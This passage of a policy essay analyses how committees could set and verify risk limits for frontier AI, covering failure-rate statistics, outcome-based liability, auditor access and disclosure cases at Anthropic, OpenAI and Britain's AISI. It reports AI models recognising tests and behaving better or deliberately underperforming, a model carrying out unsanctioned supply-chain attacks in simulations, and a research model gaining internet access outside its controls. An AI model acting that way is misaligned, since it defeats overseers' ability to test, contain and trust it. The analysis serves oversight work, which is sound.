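Developers could help most with the estimate for restricted release. Their records of failed safeguards would show whether vetted access cuts attackers' use to 1.5%, which Anterola and colleagues count among the inputs that could change the verdict. Insurers and security firms could improve the figures on attacks and damage. Neither group knows how many extra attacks a new model will cause, and that number affects the whole estimate.

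| Input | Public | Only developers hold | Nobody has |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attacks | Victim surveys, complaints to police | Usage records, including accounts banned for misuse | How many extra attacks a new model will cause |
| Success rate | Some practice-range results | Unreleased test results and full test logs | A reliable conversion from test scores to success against real targets |
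| Damage per success | Surveys and breach-cost studies, with wide error | Little | The cost of kinds of attack that have not yet happened |
| Attackers' use under restricted release | Descriptions of access rules and safeguards | Failure rates of identity checks, refusals and monitoring | How much misuse goes undetected |
| Help to defenders | Some studies of AI-based detection | How security teams use the model | The net effect on cybercrime |
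| Biological attack | Some test scores and summaries of trials | Full trial data | The success rate of the whole process, with or without AI |
| Speed of AI research | Index scores and release dates | When models were ready, and how much of the research AI did | How fast progress would have been without AI |

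## What testing from outside can establish

Suppose the committee on hospital cyberattacks decides that a model may help with no more than one in a million requests to plan such an attack. An outside tester, who can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs, makes many of these requests, and the model refuses them all. The tester can then use the number of requests to calculate how low a failure rate this result supports.

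### The rule of three

Let p be the chance that the model fails a single test, in this case by helping. The chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is high, a long run without failures would take a lot of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so they look for the failure rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

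p ≈ 3/n

A tester who runs n tests and sees no failures can rule out failure rates above about 3/n at 95% confidence, but can't support a claim that the rate is lower than that. If the rate were 3/n, the tester would expect three failures in n tests and would see none only about one time in 20.

| Failure rate the tester wants to rule out | Tests needed, with no failures | Time to mark the answers |
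|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 50 hours |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 25 working years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 25,000 working years |

The last column assumes that a person takes one minute to judge each answer and works 2,000 hours a year. The test counts are minimums because they assume the model never fails. If it fails once, the bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the tester needs about 4.7 million tests to support a claim of one in a million.

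A low failure rate per request can also add up to many failures. If people sent a model 100 million requests a day and it failed on one in a million, it would fail about 100 times a day.

The best-known use of this calculation is for driverless cars. In the United States, human drivers were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety* (2016), calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were at least as safe. Dividing 3 by the human death rate gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

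That assumes no deaths. To measure a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%, testers would have to observe about 96 deaths. This would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

### Why very low rates are out of reach

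Software engineers had already met this problem in aircraft. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) considers a flight computer that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than aviation's usual limit of one in a billion per hour. A computer that just met this limit would fail on average once in 10 billion hours. Engineers testing one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

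Butler and Finelli of NASA also examined a common shortcut, in which engineers test a program, fix each bug they find and extrapolate the improvement. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first fix and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend had continued, the engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target. Finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years, because the rarest bugs take longest to appear.

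Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by a different route. They imagined an observer who knows only that a system has run for a time T without failing. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failing is T ÷ (T + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the system has an even chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and about a one in 1,000 chance of lasting another million.

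An observer can justify more confidence than this only by starting with good reasons to trust the system. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that an observer who concludes from a 1,000-hour test that a system will probably last a million hours must essentially have believed this before the test began.

According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard for safety-related electronic systems, IEC 61508, recommends statistical testing but recognises that very high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate this way. Requirements have nonetheless become stricter. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) compares the emergency protection systems of two British reactor designs. Sizewell B's was allowed to fail at most once in 10 million demands, and the one proposed for the UK EPR at most once in a billion. By the rule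 of three, this raises the number of failure-free tests needed from 30 million to 3 billion.

Neither pair of researchers claimed that a one-in-a-billion rate is always impossible to test. Butler and Finelli described an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but process them quickly. If the flight computer needed only one input a month, and engineers could test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected wait would fall from 1.14 million years to 16 days. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that people had wrongly credited them with a fixed numerical limit. The lowest rate that testers can support depends on the system and on how much testing they can do, and cheaper computers had already made much longer tests possible.

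A developer can run thousands of copies of a model at once, so three million short requests are affordable, at least if another AI model marks the answers. Tests of AI agents are slower and more expensive. If each attempt to break into a practice network cost $100, for example, 3,000 attempts would cost $300,000 and three million would cost $300 million.

As testing gets cheaper, doubts about the tests matter more. Littlewood and Strigini mention two sources of doubt, the test software and the method for deciding whether an answer is right. If an AI that marks the answers misses half of all failures at random, n tests with no detected failures support only the claim that the failure rate is below 6/n. If it always misses one kind of failure, no number of tests it marks will reveal that kind.

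### Misuse, updates and hidden ability

The rule of three also depends on three assumptions that are all doubtful for frontier AI: the tests resemble real use, the system does not change afterwards, and it behaves in tests as it does elsewhere.

**Misuse.** Attackers search for failures that ordinary users would come across only by accident. Suppose a model's safeguards fail for only one phrasing in 10 million. A tester who tries three million phrasings at random has a 74% chance of finding no failure, and can then correctly report a failure rate below one in a million. An attacker who finds the bad phrasing can get past the safeguards on every request, and can post it online so that others can too.

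Developers can hire skilled people to attack the model before criminals do. This is more realistic than random testing, but the rule of three does not apply, because the attempts are not a random sample of future attacks. If a team fails to break the safeguards in 500 hours, the committee still doesn't know how a larger team, or one with a new method, would do. Ziosi and colleagues describe the methods for anticipating misuse as immature and note that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

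Mechanical engineers prepare for unusual conditions by testing a part under more stress than it will meet in use. A beam that holds twice its intended load should hold the normal one. Littlewood and Strigini explain that this rarely works for software, because software fails on particular combinations of inputs rather than under too much of one kind of stress. For example, an AI model that refuses a thousand blatantly harmful requests may still comply with a harmful request that looks innocent.

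Test results apply only to the version tested. After an update, the count of passed tests strictly speaking restarts at zero, unless someone can show that the change doesn't affect the behaviour in question. Even a fix can reduce reliability, and Littlewood and Strigini warn that there is no upper bound on how much. A developer that updated its model every month and had to support a failure rate of one in a million would need three million new tests a month. Connecting the model to new tools also restarts the count, even if the model itself stays the same.

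A developer might argue that its previous models were safe, so the next one probably is too. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this argument. After n successes in n projects, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one succeeds at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After ten safe models that is 11/12, which leaves about an 8% chance that the eleventh is unsafe. The formula treats all the projects as alike, which favors a developer whose models become more capable each time.

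A clean result on a capability test shows only that the model failed at the dangerous task under the test's conditions. If a model fails to break into a practice network in 3,000 attempts, the tester can say that it succeeds less than once in 1,000 attempts with those instructions, tools and computing time. An attacker using the same model with better tools might succeed once in five attempts. Another 3,000 attempts with the original tools would make the tester's estimate more precise, but would not show how often that attacker would succeed.

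A tester can reduce this problem by trying many prompts and tools, and by training the model further on similar tasks if the developer permits it. The committee could then add a safety margin for whatever the tester missed. Its size would be a guess, because it has to cover improvements nobody has made yet.

A test can also mislead if the model recognises it, because the model may then behave better than it otherwise would, or deliberately do badly at a dangerous task. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that newer models recognised tests better than older ones in every closed-source model family it examined. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even three billion clean tests would be evidence of a low failure rate only in situations that the model takes to be tests.

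*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation. It is less clear how often such recognition changes what models do. The same paper cites research by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are being tested. So the committee shouldn't assume that every good result comes from a model behaving well only because it is being tested, but it can't reliably tell from outside which results do.

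### What internal evidence adds

Outside tests can support only a modest claim, so most of the confidence in a very low failure rate must come from elsewhere. For an aircraft or a reactor, it comes largely from knowing how the design works, but not every design allows this. Johnson and Butler, in *Design for Validation*, argue that engineers can apply mathematical proof to a life-critical computer only if its designers built it with proof in mind. Engineers can calculate its reliability accurately only if few of its parts interact and those interactions are simple.

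A frontier model meets neither condition. No designer chose its weights one by one. A proof would also need an exact definition of the behaviour to rule out, and nobody can write one for "helping with an attack on a hospital". So the committee would have to rely on weaker internal evidence from training records, reasoning traces and interpretability research.

Training records are probably the most dependable of these. They can show whether the test questions were in the training data and whether the developer tested the version it released. They can also reveal known faults, such as the faulty rewards that Kaplan warns about. An auditor can verify much of this if the records are complete. But nobody has a reliable method for predicting from these records how often the model will fail.

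Reasoning traces give more direct evidence about a model's behaviour. A trace that contains a plan to deceive the tester is a strong reason to stop and investigate, but a trace without one is much weaker evidence of safety. Li and colleagues treat what models write about being tested as a lower bound on their awareness of it, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. OpenAI found that newer models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, so traces may become less informative over time.

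An example with invented numbers shows how much a clean set of traces might lower the estimated risk. Suppose the committee thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is dangerous, and that checking its traces would expose 80% of dangerous models with no false alarms. If the check finds nothing, the chance that the model is dangerous falls to 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.90), or about 2%. This is a useful reduction, but the risk is still far above one in a million. Nobody knows the true detection rate, because measuring it would require a large collection of models already known to be dangerous.

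Outside tests can't show whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested, but interpretability, the study of a model's internal computations, could in principle. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes an encouraging experiment by Hua and colleagues, who trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input), they got it to behave during a test as it did with real users.

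An auditor with access to another model's internals could use this method to make tests of that model more realistic. But Hua and colleagues had created the hidden behaviour themselves, so they knew what to look for and could tell when they had found it. An auditor who finds no hidden behaviour in a commercial model can't tell whether there is none or the method missed it. Researchers in 2026 can identify some meaningful signals inside a model and change its behaviour by altering them, but they can't yet list everything the model might do.

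The different kinds of evidence support each other. Good training records give more reason to think a test was fair, and interpretability can show whether the model treated it as a test. Littlewood and Strigini found that, for ordinary software, a good development process and a long failure-free test together justify more confidence than either does alone, but not dramatically more. For AI, internal evidence is currently better at exposing a dangerous model than at showing that a model is safe. It is still worth having, since a committee can refuse a model because of one serious fault, even though one clean inspection isn't enough to approve it.

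### When outcomes may be enough

Regulators could reasonably limit the harm an AI product causes without knowing how it works. They could count how often it hurts people, compare the count with a limit, and make the company pay for the damage.

Testing from outside can work well for driverless cars. By Kalra and Paddock's calculation, it takes a discouraging number of miles to compare death rates, but injuries and crashes are far more common than deaths. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three a fleet would need only about 4 million injury-free miles to show that its injury rate is lower. Real fleets do have crashes and need more miles than that, but testing them can still give a clear answer.

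Waymo, which runs the largest American robotaxi service, reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Over that distance they had 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths than human drivers would have had in the same areas, or about 3 instead of 58. They also had 82% fewer crashes with any injury.

Independent researchers have confirmed the general finding using older data. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counts 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, a rate 68% below that of human drivers. The researchers did not need the cars' software to calculate this rate.

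Liability gives a developer a reason to act on information that regulators never see. Suppose an AI agent that manages business files destroys important data 1,000 times a year, and the developer has to pay $100,000 each time. A safeguard that prevents half of these losses saves the developer $50 million a year. If it costs $20 million, the developer will want to install it, even if the regulator doesn't know it exists.

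For harms such as an AI agent deleting someone's files, a limit on outcomes may well be better than a limit based on internal evidence. Lost files are common enough to count, the owner notices, and the logs usually show which agent deleted them. An outcome limit also avoids the problem of unrealistic tests, because the evidence comes from real use.

Outcome limits still require some disclosure, though of a simpler kind. IIHS points out that companies have to report crashes to the federal government but not miles driven. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often other companies' cars crash. A regulator of file-managing agents would likewise need the number of sessions as well as the number of losses.

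The reports also have to be comparable. *Rise of the machines*, an IIHS study, excluded about a quarter of the crash reports, some because the automation was off, and judged only 22% of the rest serious enough that a driver would probably have told the police. It calls this way of sorting reports unsustainable as fleets grow.

### Where outcome limits stop working

Counting outcomes works badly for rare harms. Waymo's 271.3 million miles are almost exactly the distance in Kalra and Paddock's calculation. At the national rate for human drivers, about three people would have died over that distance, so even a record with no deaths would barely support the claim that driverless cars cause fewer deaths. Waymo's main comparison sensibly combines deaths with serious injuries, but it doesn't establish whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths alone.

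A good safety record also doesn't show that a system is safe in new conditions. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has mapped in advance. People constantly use general-purpose models for new tasks, and a developer may replace a model within months, before a record of rare harms can build up.

Hospital cyberattacks are also difficult to count because the harm is hard to trace to a model. If a patient died after criminals shut down a hospital's computers, an investigator would have to establish that the delay in treatment caused the death, identify the attackers, and show that they used a particular model and couldn't have succeeded without it. The hospital has no access to the evidence for this last step. That evidence may be in the developer's usage records, or it may not exist if the attackers ran a downloaded model on their own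 machines. A developer has little reason to fear a lawsuit if nobody can connect it to the harm.

Liability also weakens when the damage is more than the company can pay. Suppose a model has a one-in-1,000 chance per year of causing $100 billion of damage. The expected harm is $100 million a year, so a safeguard that removed the risk would be worth up to that much to society each year. If the developer has only $10 billion to lose, its expected loss is $10 million a year, and it would turn down a safeguard costing $50 million a year. Compulsory insurance could reduce this gap, but the insurer would have to estimate the same unknown probability.

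A record of outcomes comes too late to be the main protection against a catastrophe. Even Waymo relies on a safety case, not its crash record, to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release. It uses the crash record afterwards to check whether the process worked.

A developer could instead release a model to a few users and expand only if nothing goes wrong. This is sensible for harms that people can repair, but a short clean record is little evidence that a model won't cause irreparable ones. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, with no other evidence, a model that has not yet failed has an even chance of failing before its total use doubles. If the failure is a lost database, the developer can pay for it and fix the fault before expanding further, but if it is a biological attack, people will already have died when the committee learns that the limit was too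 loose.

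## Deciding what developers must disclose, and to whom

If a committee can't wait for data on deaths and can't learn enough by querying the model, it has to ask the developer for evidence. The developer will want to keep some of that evidence private, sometimes for good reasons, so the committee has to decide what it needs and whether the public, an auditor or a government should see it.

### Degrees of access

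*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't audit a model properly if they can only send inputs and read outputs. It calls for auditors to also have "white-box" access, to examine the weights and computations and train the model further, and "outside-the-box" access to documents such as training records and the developer's own test results.

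An auditor who has the model's weights can calculate how a small change to a request would change the answer, and use this to find a request that gets past the safeguards. An auditor without the weights has to search by trial and error.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that outside testing is the minimum an audit needs. Such tests are easy to repeat, work on any kind of model and put fewer secrets at risk. The paper also describes their results as "guaranteed to be faithful to how the AI system would behave in practice". That claim no longer holds up well, because newer models often recognise tests and may behave differently during them. The two papers are otherwise compatible, since outside testing can be necessary for an audit without being sufficient.

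| Access | What it adds | What the tester can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Public use | The product as customers get it | How often the safeguards fail in the situations tried |
| Safeguards off | Answers to dangerous requests, without refusals or filters | The least that the model can do |
| Reasoning traces | The model's working text before its answer | Whether it wrote down a plan to deceive, or a suspicion that it was in a test |
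| Further training | A chance to improve the model at the dangerous task | Roughly what a determined thief could get out of it |
| Weights and computations | Faster searches for failures, and changes to the model's activations | Whether some behaviour depends on the model recognising a test |
| Training and test records | Data, faulty rewards and unfavourable results | Whether a published score deserves belief |
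| Staff and internal systems | Interviews, logs and release decisions | How the company uses the model in-house |

An auditor doesn't always need the rows in this order. For example, logs and interviews are much better than the weights for finding out whether a company lets AI agents run unsupervised.

By 2026 several developers had given evaluators much more than outside access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read those models' raw reasoning traces. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that a METR team now had "employee-like access".

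Not every evaluation goes that deep. When METR (2026) assessed how well Claude Mythos 5.1 could do AI research, Anthropic gave it scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one staff member and ten working days with the model, including its visible reasoning. METR ran a few tests of its own but based its conclusions mainly on what Anthropic supplied. It could judge whether the scores supported a conclusion, but it mostly had to assume they were right. Anthropic could also edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text.

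### Who should see the evidence

If a developer publishes its evidence, anyone can object to it. Auditors can examine evidence that is too sensitive to publish, but everyone else has to trust the auditors. Governments can compare several developers' evidence with intelligence about attackers and can stop a release.

How far the public should trust an auditor depends partly on who chooses it and what it stands to lose. Anthropic says its evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company, and METR took no payment for its autumn assessment, though it received free use of Anthropic's models. But Anthropic picks its own evaluators, including METR, SecureBio and Accenture. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), one member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's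 work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose future access if it criticised a company's redactions.

A standards body could deal with much of this by accrediting auditors and assigning them to developers. An auditor would then keep its access even after writing a harsh report, and developers couldn't choose a more lenient auditor.

Government testers have weaknesses too. A government may want to keep secret the software flaws a model finds, because its spies can use them. Testers also have to contain the models they test. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has published an incident report on unsanctioned behaviour by an AI agent during a routine cyber evaluation. On 1 October 2026 it described the security changes it had made since, and the work that remained.

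### What secrecy can justify

Developers give four main reasons for keeping evidence private, and each covers less than they sometimes use it for.

The risk of theft is a good reason not to give auditors copies of a model's weights. If ten auditors each hold a copy, and each copy has an independent 1% chance of leaking per year, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6% a year. Auditors can instead work on the developer's own computers, with tools for training the model further and examining its activations, so that the weights stay with the developer. Casper and colleagues recommended arrangements of this kind.

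A developer also shouldn't publish anything that would directly help an attacker, such as a working method for getting past the safeguards or the practical details of a biological weapons trial. The committee needs failure rates to estimate residual risk, and a criminal gains very little from reading that the filters stopped 99.7% of harmful requests, so the developer can publish those rates immediately. It can describe the method for getting past the safeguards once it has fixed the flaw.

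Trade secrets are harder to judge. Anthropic says that details of its computing power and training are commercially sensitive, and has argued that disclosing them could speed up its rivals. If a company found a way to train models twice as efficiently, publishing the method would probably make everyone's models more capable sooner, which a committee worried about safety might not want.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues the opposite, asking companies to reveal much more about the science of AI progress, how far they have automated their research, and any incidents along the way, so that society can prepare. This conflicts less with protecting trade secrets than it seems to, because a rival that learns progress has doubled doesn't learn the training method behind it. The trade-secrets argument therefore supports withholding methods, but it is a poor reason to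 withhold totals, forecasts or the probability that a company has crossed its own threshold.

Developers can game a test if they know the questions. Suppose a committee restricts any model that completes more than 25% of the tasks on a hacking test, and a model can complete half of them. If its developer knows 60% of the tasks in advance and trains the model to fail those, the score drops to 0.4 × 50%, or 20%, and the model passes. On new tasks, the model would score about 50%, which would show that it exceeds the limit.

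This is a reason to keep questions secret before a test. It doesn't apply to the scoring method, the computing time allowed or the results. Testers can also publish the questions after retiring them. They will have to retire questions quickly, because a developer that runs the model on its own servers can record each one as it arrives.

### METR inside Anthropic

In the fullest test of private disclosure so far, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied the company's internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 employees.

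Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny, METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The published part of the evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, on which scores rose 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses of the scores gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

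Access to unreleased models' scores seems to have changed the estimate of Anthropic's progress. Anterola and colleagues, working from published scores, had put progress up to Mythos Preview at 2.66 times the earlier trend. METR could include models that Anthropic never released and date each model by the day most employees got it, which outsiders can't do. The two analyses also used different periods, so access probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

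METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the main gaps as intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A committee deciding how soon to review a limit would want to check that finding, but Anthropic redacted details about bottlenecks.

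METR had the right to say when Anthropic had redacted something and whether a finding depended on it. This right is valuable because it at least lets readers know how much they are taking on trust. In the spring, METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report. It read five passages that were left out of the public version and asked the company more than two dozen questions, and Anthropic cut nothing from METR's review. By November, METR had far more access but could publish a smaller share of what mattered.

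*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the wording of the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor ...". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below 2. It thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

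A factor of 2 matters because Anthropic's own threshold for automated research refers to a doubled rate of progress. Someone who read only the public report would have thought the company was below that threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic could have published its uncertainty in August without revealing anything about how it trains models.

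Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety framework, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them by saying the details could show other labs how to go faster. That may well be true of the estimates of algorithmic progress, but it is hard to see how it justifies the August wording.

Even the full evidence would not show whether Anthropic had crossed a limit of 2, because METR saw it and still couldn't tell. A looser limit is easier to check. A company whose progress is probably between 1.3 and 3 times the old rate is well below the fivefold limit that Anterola and colleagues proposed. A standards body should therefore find out how precise the evidence can be before it picks a number. If it sets the limit close to the likely value, the company and its auditor can argue indefinitely about whether the limit has been crossed.

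### Anthropic's measurements of itself

In September 2026 Anthropic began publishing figures about its own operations. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives a snapshot of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic also promised to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, who would monitor these figures with access similar to that of its own risk assessors.

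The public therefore has a starting point for limits that nobody could sensibly have proposed before. For example, a committee could require that the share of agents' actions under effective oversight not fall as AI takes over more of the research. But each number depends on definitions that the company chose. Suppose a rule requires developers to use at least 10% of their compute for safety, and a company uses 6% for work that is clearly about safety and 8% for work that also improves its products. The company complies only if the second kind of work counts as safety, which brings its total to 14%.

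An auditor could settle this by looking at the individual projects. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR reached a conclusion. So the public has Anthropic's compute figures without METR's confirmation. If a committee wants to use such a figure in a limit, the developer must not be able to cancel the audit.

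Anthropic's August risk report also disclosed two things that a committee testing only the public product could not have found. The blogger thezvi says in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it covers an unreleased model, called Model 2, which scored 62.8% on a test of how well models can substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the report also revealed that the models had been used privately on a large scale without one of their main safeguards.

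The report covered only the period up to 15 July. A delay of about a month is reasonable for a public document, but a government that may have to stop a model from being used in-house needs the information sooner.

### Britain's tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI gave its Astra model a "Critical" cyber rating on its own evidence, and the British government's AISI later supported that rating independently. On 1 December 2026, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*, AISI reported that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every run they completed. They did so without help, and AISI had not planted any way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never taken over the network.

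Of the four cases, this one comes closest to what a standards body needs, because an outside organisation used its own test to compare a model with a stated capability threshold. AISI also published the conditions that favoured the models: their safeguards were off, no defenders were at work, and a setup error had given them more initial access than intended. The result is strong evidence of ability, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how likely an attack is to succeed against staff who are watching, or how often Astra's safeguards would have stopped the attacker.

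Outsiders can't repeat the test, because they have neither the network nor a version of Astra without safeguards. They can compare it with other tests, though. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by a company that tests AI models for cyber risks, also found a large improvement over GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws in real systems, easy | 14% | 63% |
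| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | None solved | None solved |
| Simulated attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |

Astra would exceed a limit defined by AISI's hardest network but stay within one defined by Irregular's elite challenges. Both are reasonable tests of extreme hacking ability, so OpenAI's definition of Critical leaves a tester a lot of discretion. A committee can reduce that discretion by specifying in advance the test, the tools, the computing time and whether anyone is defending the target.

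Access with safeguards off also let AISI study how the model tends to behave. In September, AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the victim gets from someone else. A cyber threshold based only on ability would not cover this behavior.

### OpenAI's pause

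The fourth case involves a model that no customer could use. OpenAI disclosed in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection, and a central system can cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

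OpenAI disclosed the incident, how long the pause lasted and which controls followed. The public can't examine the model or the logs, so it has to rely on OpenAI's account of how far the model got. Without that account, outsiders would have had little chance of discovering the incident, because an unreleased model has no users who might notice a problem.

OpenAI's figures are still a good basis for a limit. A committee could require every developer to be able to halt a model within a minute, and an auditor could check this by ordering a halt without warning and timing it. The committee would also have to ask how long staff take to notice a problem, since stopping a model within 35 seconds is little use if nobody orders it until the next day.

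Bot Mutiny reports that the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks inside OpenAI and found weaknesses in the 21 July version of its system for monitoring internal agents. OpenAI says it has fixed the weaknesses that affected its live systems, but METR hasn't verified this. The obvious next step is to let the same people test the system again.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

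These cases come from two companies that chose to disclose something. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford University, gives a broader view by scoring developers on how much they tell the public. Its 100 indicators, each worth one point, cover what goes into a model, the model itself, and its release and use.

The average score in the December 2025 edition was about 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The large frontier developers finished in the middle. Companies disclosed least about their training data, their training compute and what happens after people start using their models. The researchers had changed some indicators and added companies such as Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI, so the fall doesn't necessarily mean each company had become more secretive.

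Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* shows how strict the scoring is. One indicator covers whether a company discloses the five largest sources of usage data, from its own products and services, that it used to build the model. Anthropic had said that it trained on data from Claude users who opted in, among other sources, but it scored 0.

A company's total score matters much less for setting a safety limit than its individual answers do. A company could gain dozens of points for describing its data suppliers and licences without publishing any results about dangerous abilities. IBM's score of 95 shows that it answers the questions well, but doesn't measure how dangerous its models are. The index also excludes evidence that developers show only to auditors, so nothing METR saw in confidence at Anthropic would earn a point.

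The format is still worth copying because each indicator is a precise question, and anyone can see whether the company has answered it. A standards body could write a shorter index with only the questions whose answers affect a safety limit.

### A minimum disclosure list

The list below leaves out model weights, training methods, unused test questions and working attacks. Developers have good reason to protect these, and a committee can set a limit even if they stay unpublished. Where a listed item has a sensitive part, auditors and governments see that part and the public sees the result.

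| Item | The public sees | Auditors and governments see | Decision it serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models in use in-house | How many there are, and when most staff got each one | Names and test scores, before wide use begins | Which models the limit covers |
| Tests of dangerous abilities | All scores, good and bad, with the tools, attempts and computing time allowed | Tasks, full logs and a version with safeguards off | Whether a model has crossed a capability threshold |
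| Training records | The auditor's opinion on whether the tests were fair | The records | Whether to believe the scores |
| Safeguard failures and misuse | Failure rates, banned accounts and number of users | Methods and individual cases | Which type of release to allow |
| In-house uses with safeguards reduced | Purpose and scale | Logs and access controls | Whether the limit must apply before release |
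| Incidents and pauses | What happened, when, and what changed | Logs, including how long staff took to notice | Whether to halt a model or tighten the limit |
| The case for going ahead | A range for the likelihood of each main harm, with reasons | The full argument, including staff who disagreed | Whether the residual risk is acceptable |
| Pace of AI research | An overall estimate with its range, and the division of compute | Intermediate measures and forecasts | When to review the limit |
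| Redactions | The kind of evidence missing, and which conclusions depend on it | The evidence itself | How far to rely on the auditor |

Developers already have nearly everything on this list, and Anthropic and OpenAI have each disclosed parts of it. The exception is the likelihood of each harm, which a developer may be able to estimate only within a very wide range. The developer should still publish that range, because a committee that reads "somewhere between one in 100 and one in a million" instead of "low" will know that it can't yet base a limit on the estimate.

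## Reaching public agreement on a limit

A committee with all this evidence would still need the public to accept its limit. Many people might reject the limit even if the committee showed that it allows far fewer deaths than road traffic causes, because they don't judge risks by the number of deaths alone.

### Dread, unfamiliarity and choice

Suppose one technology kills about 100 people a year, one at a time, and another has a 1% chance each year of an accident that kills 10,000. Both cause 100 expected deaths a year, but most people would find the second more alarming.

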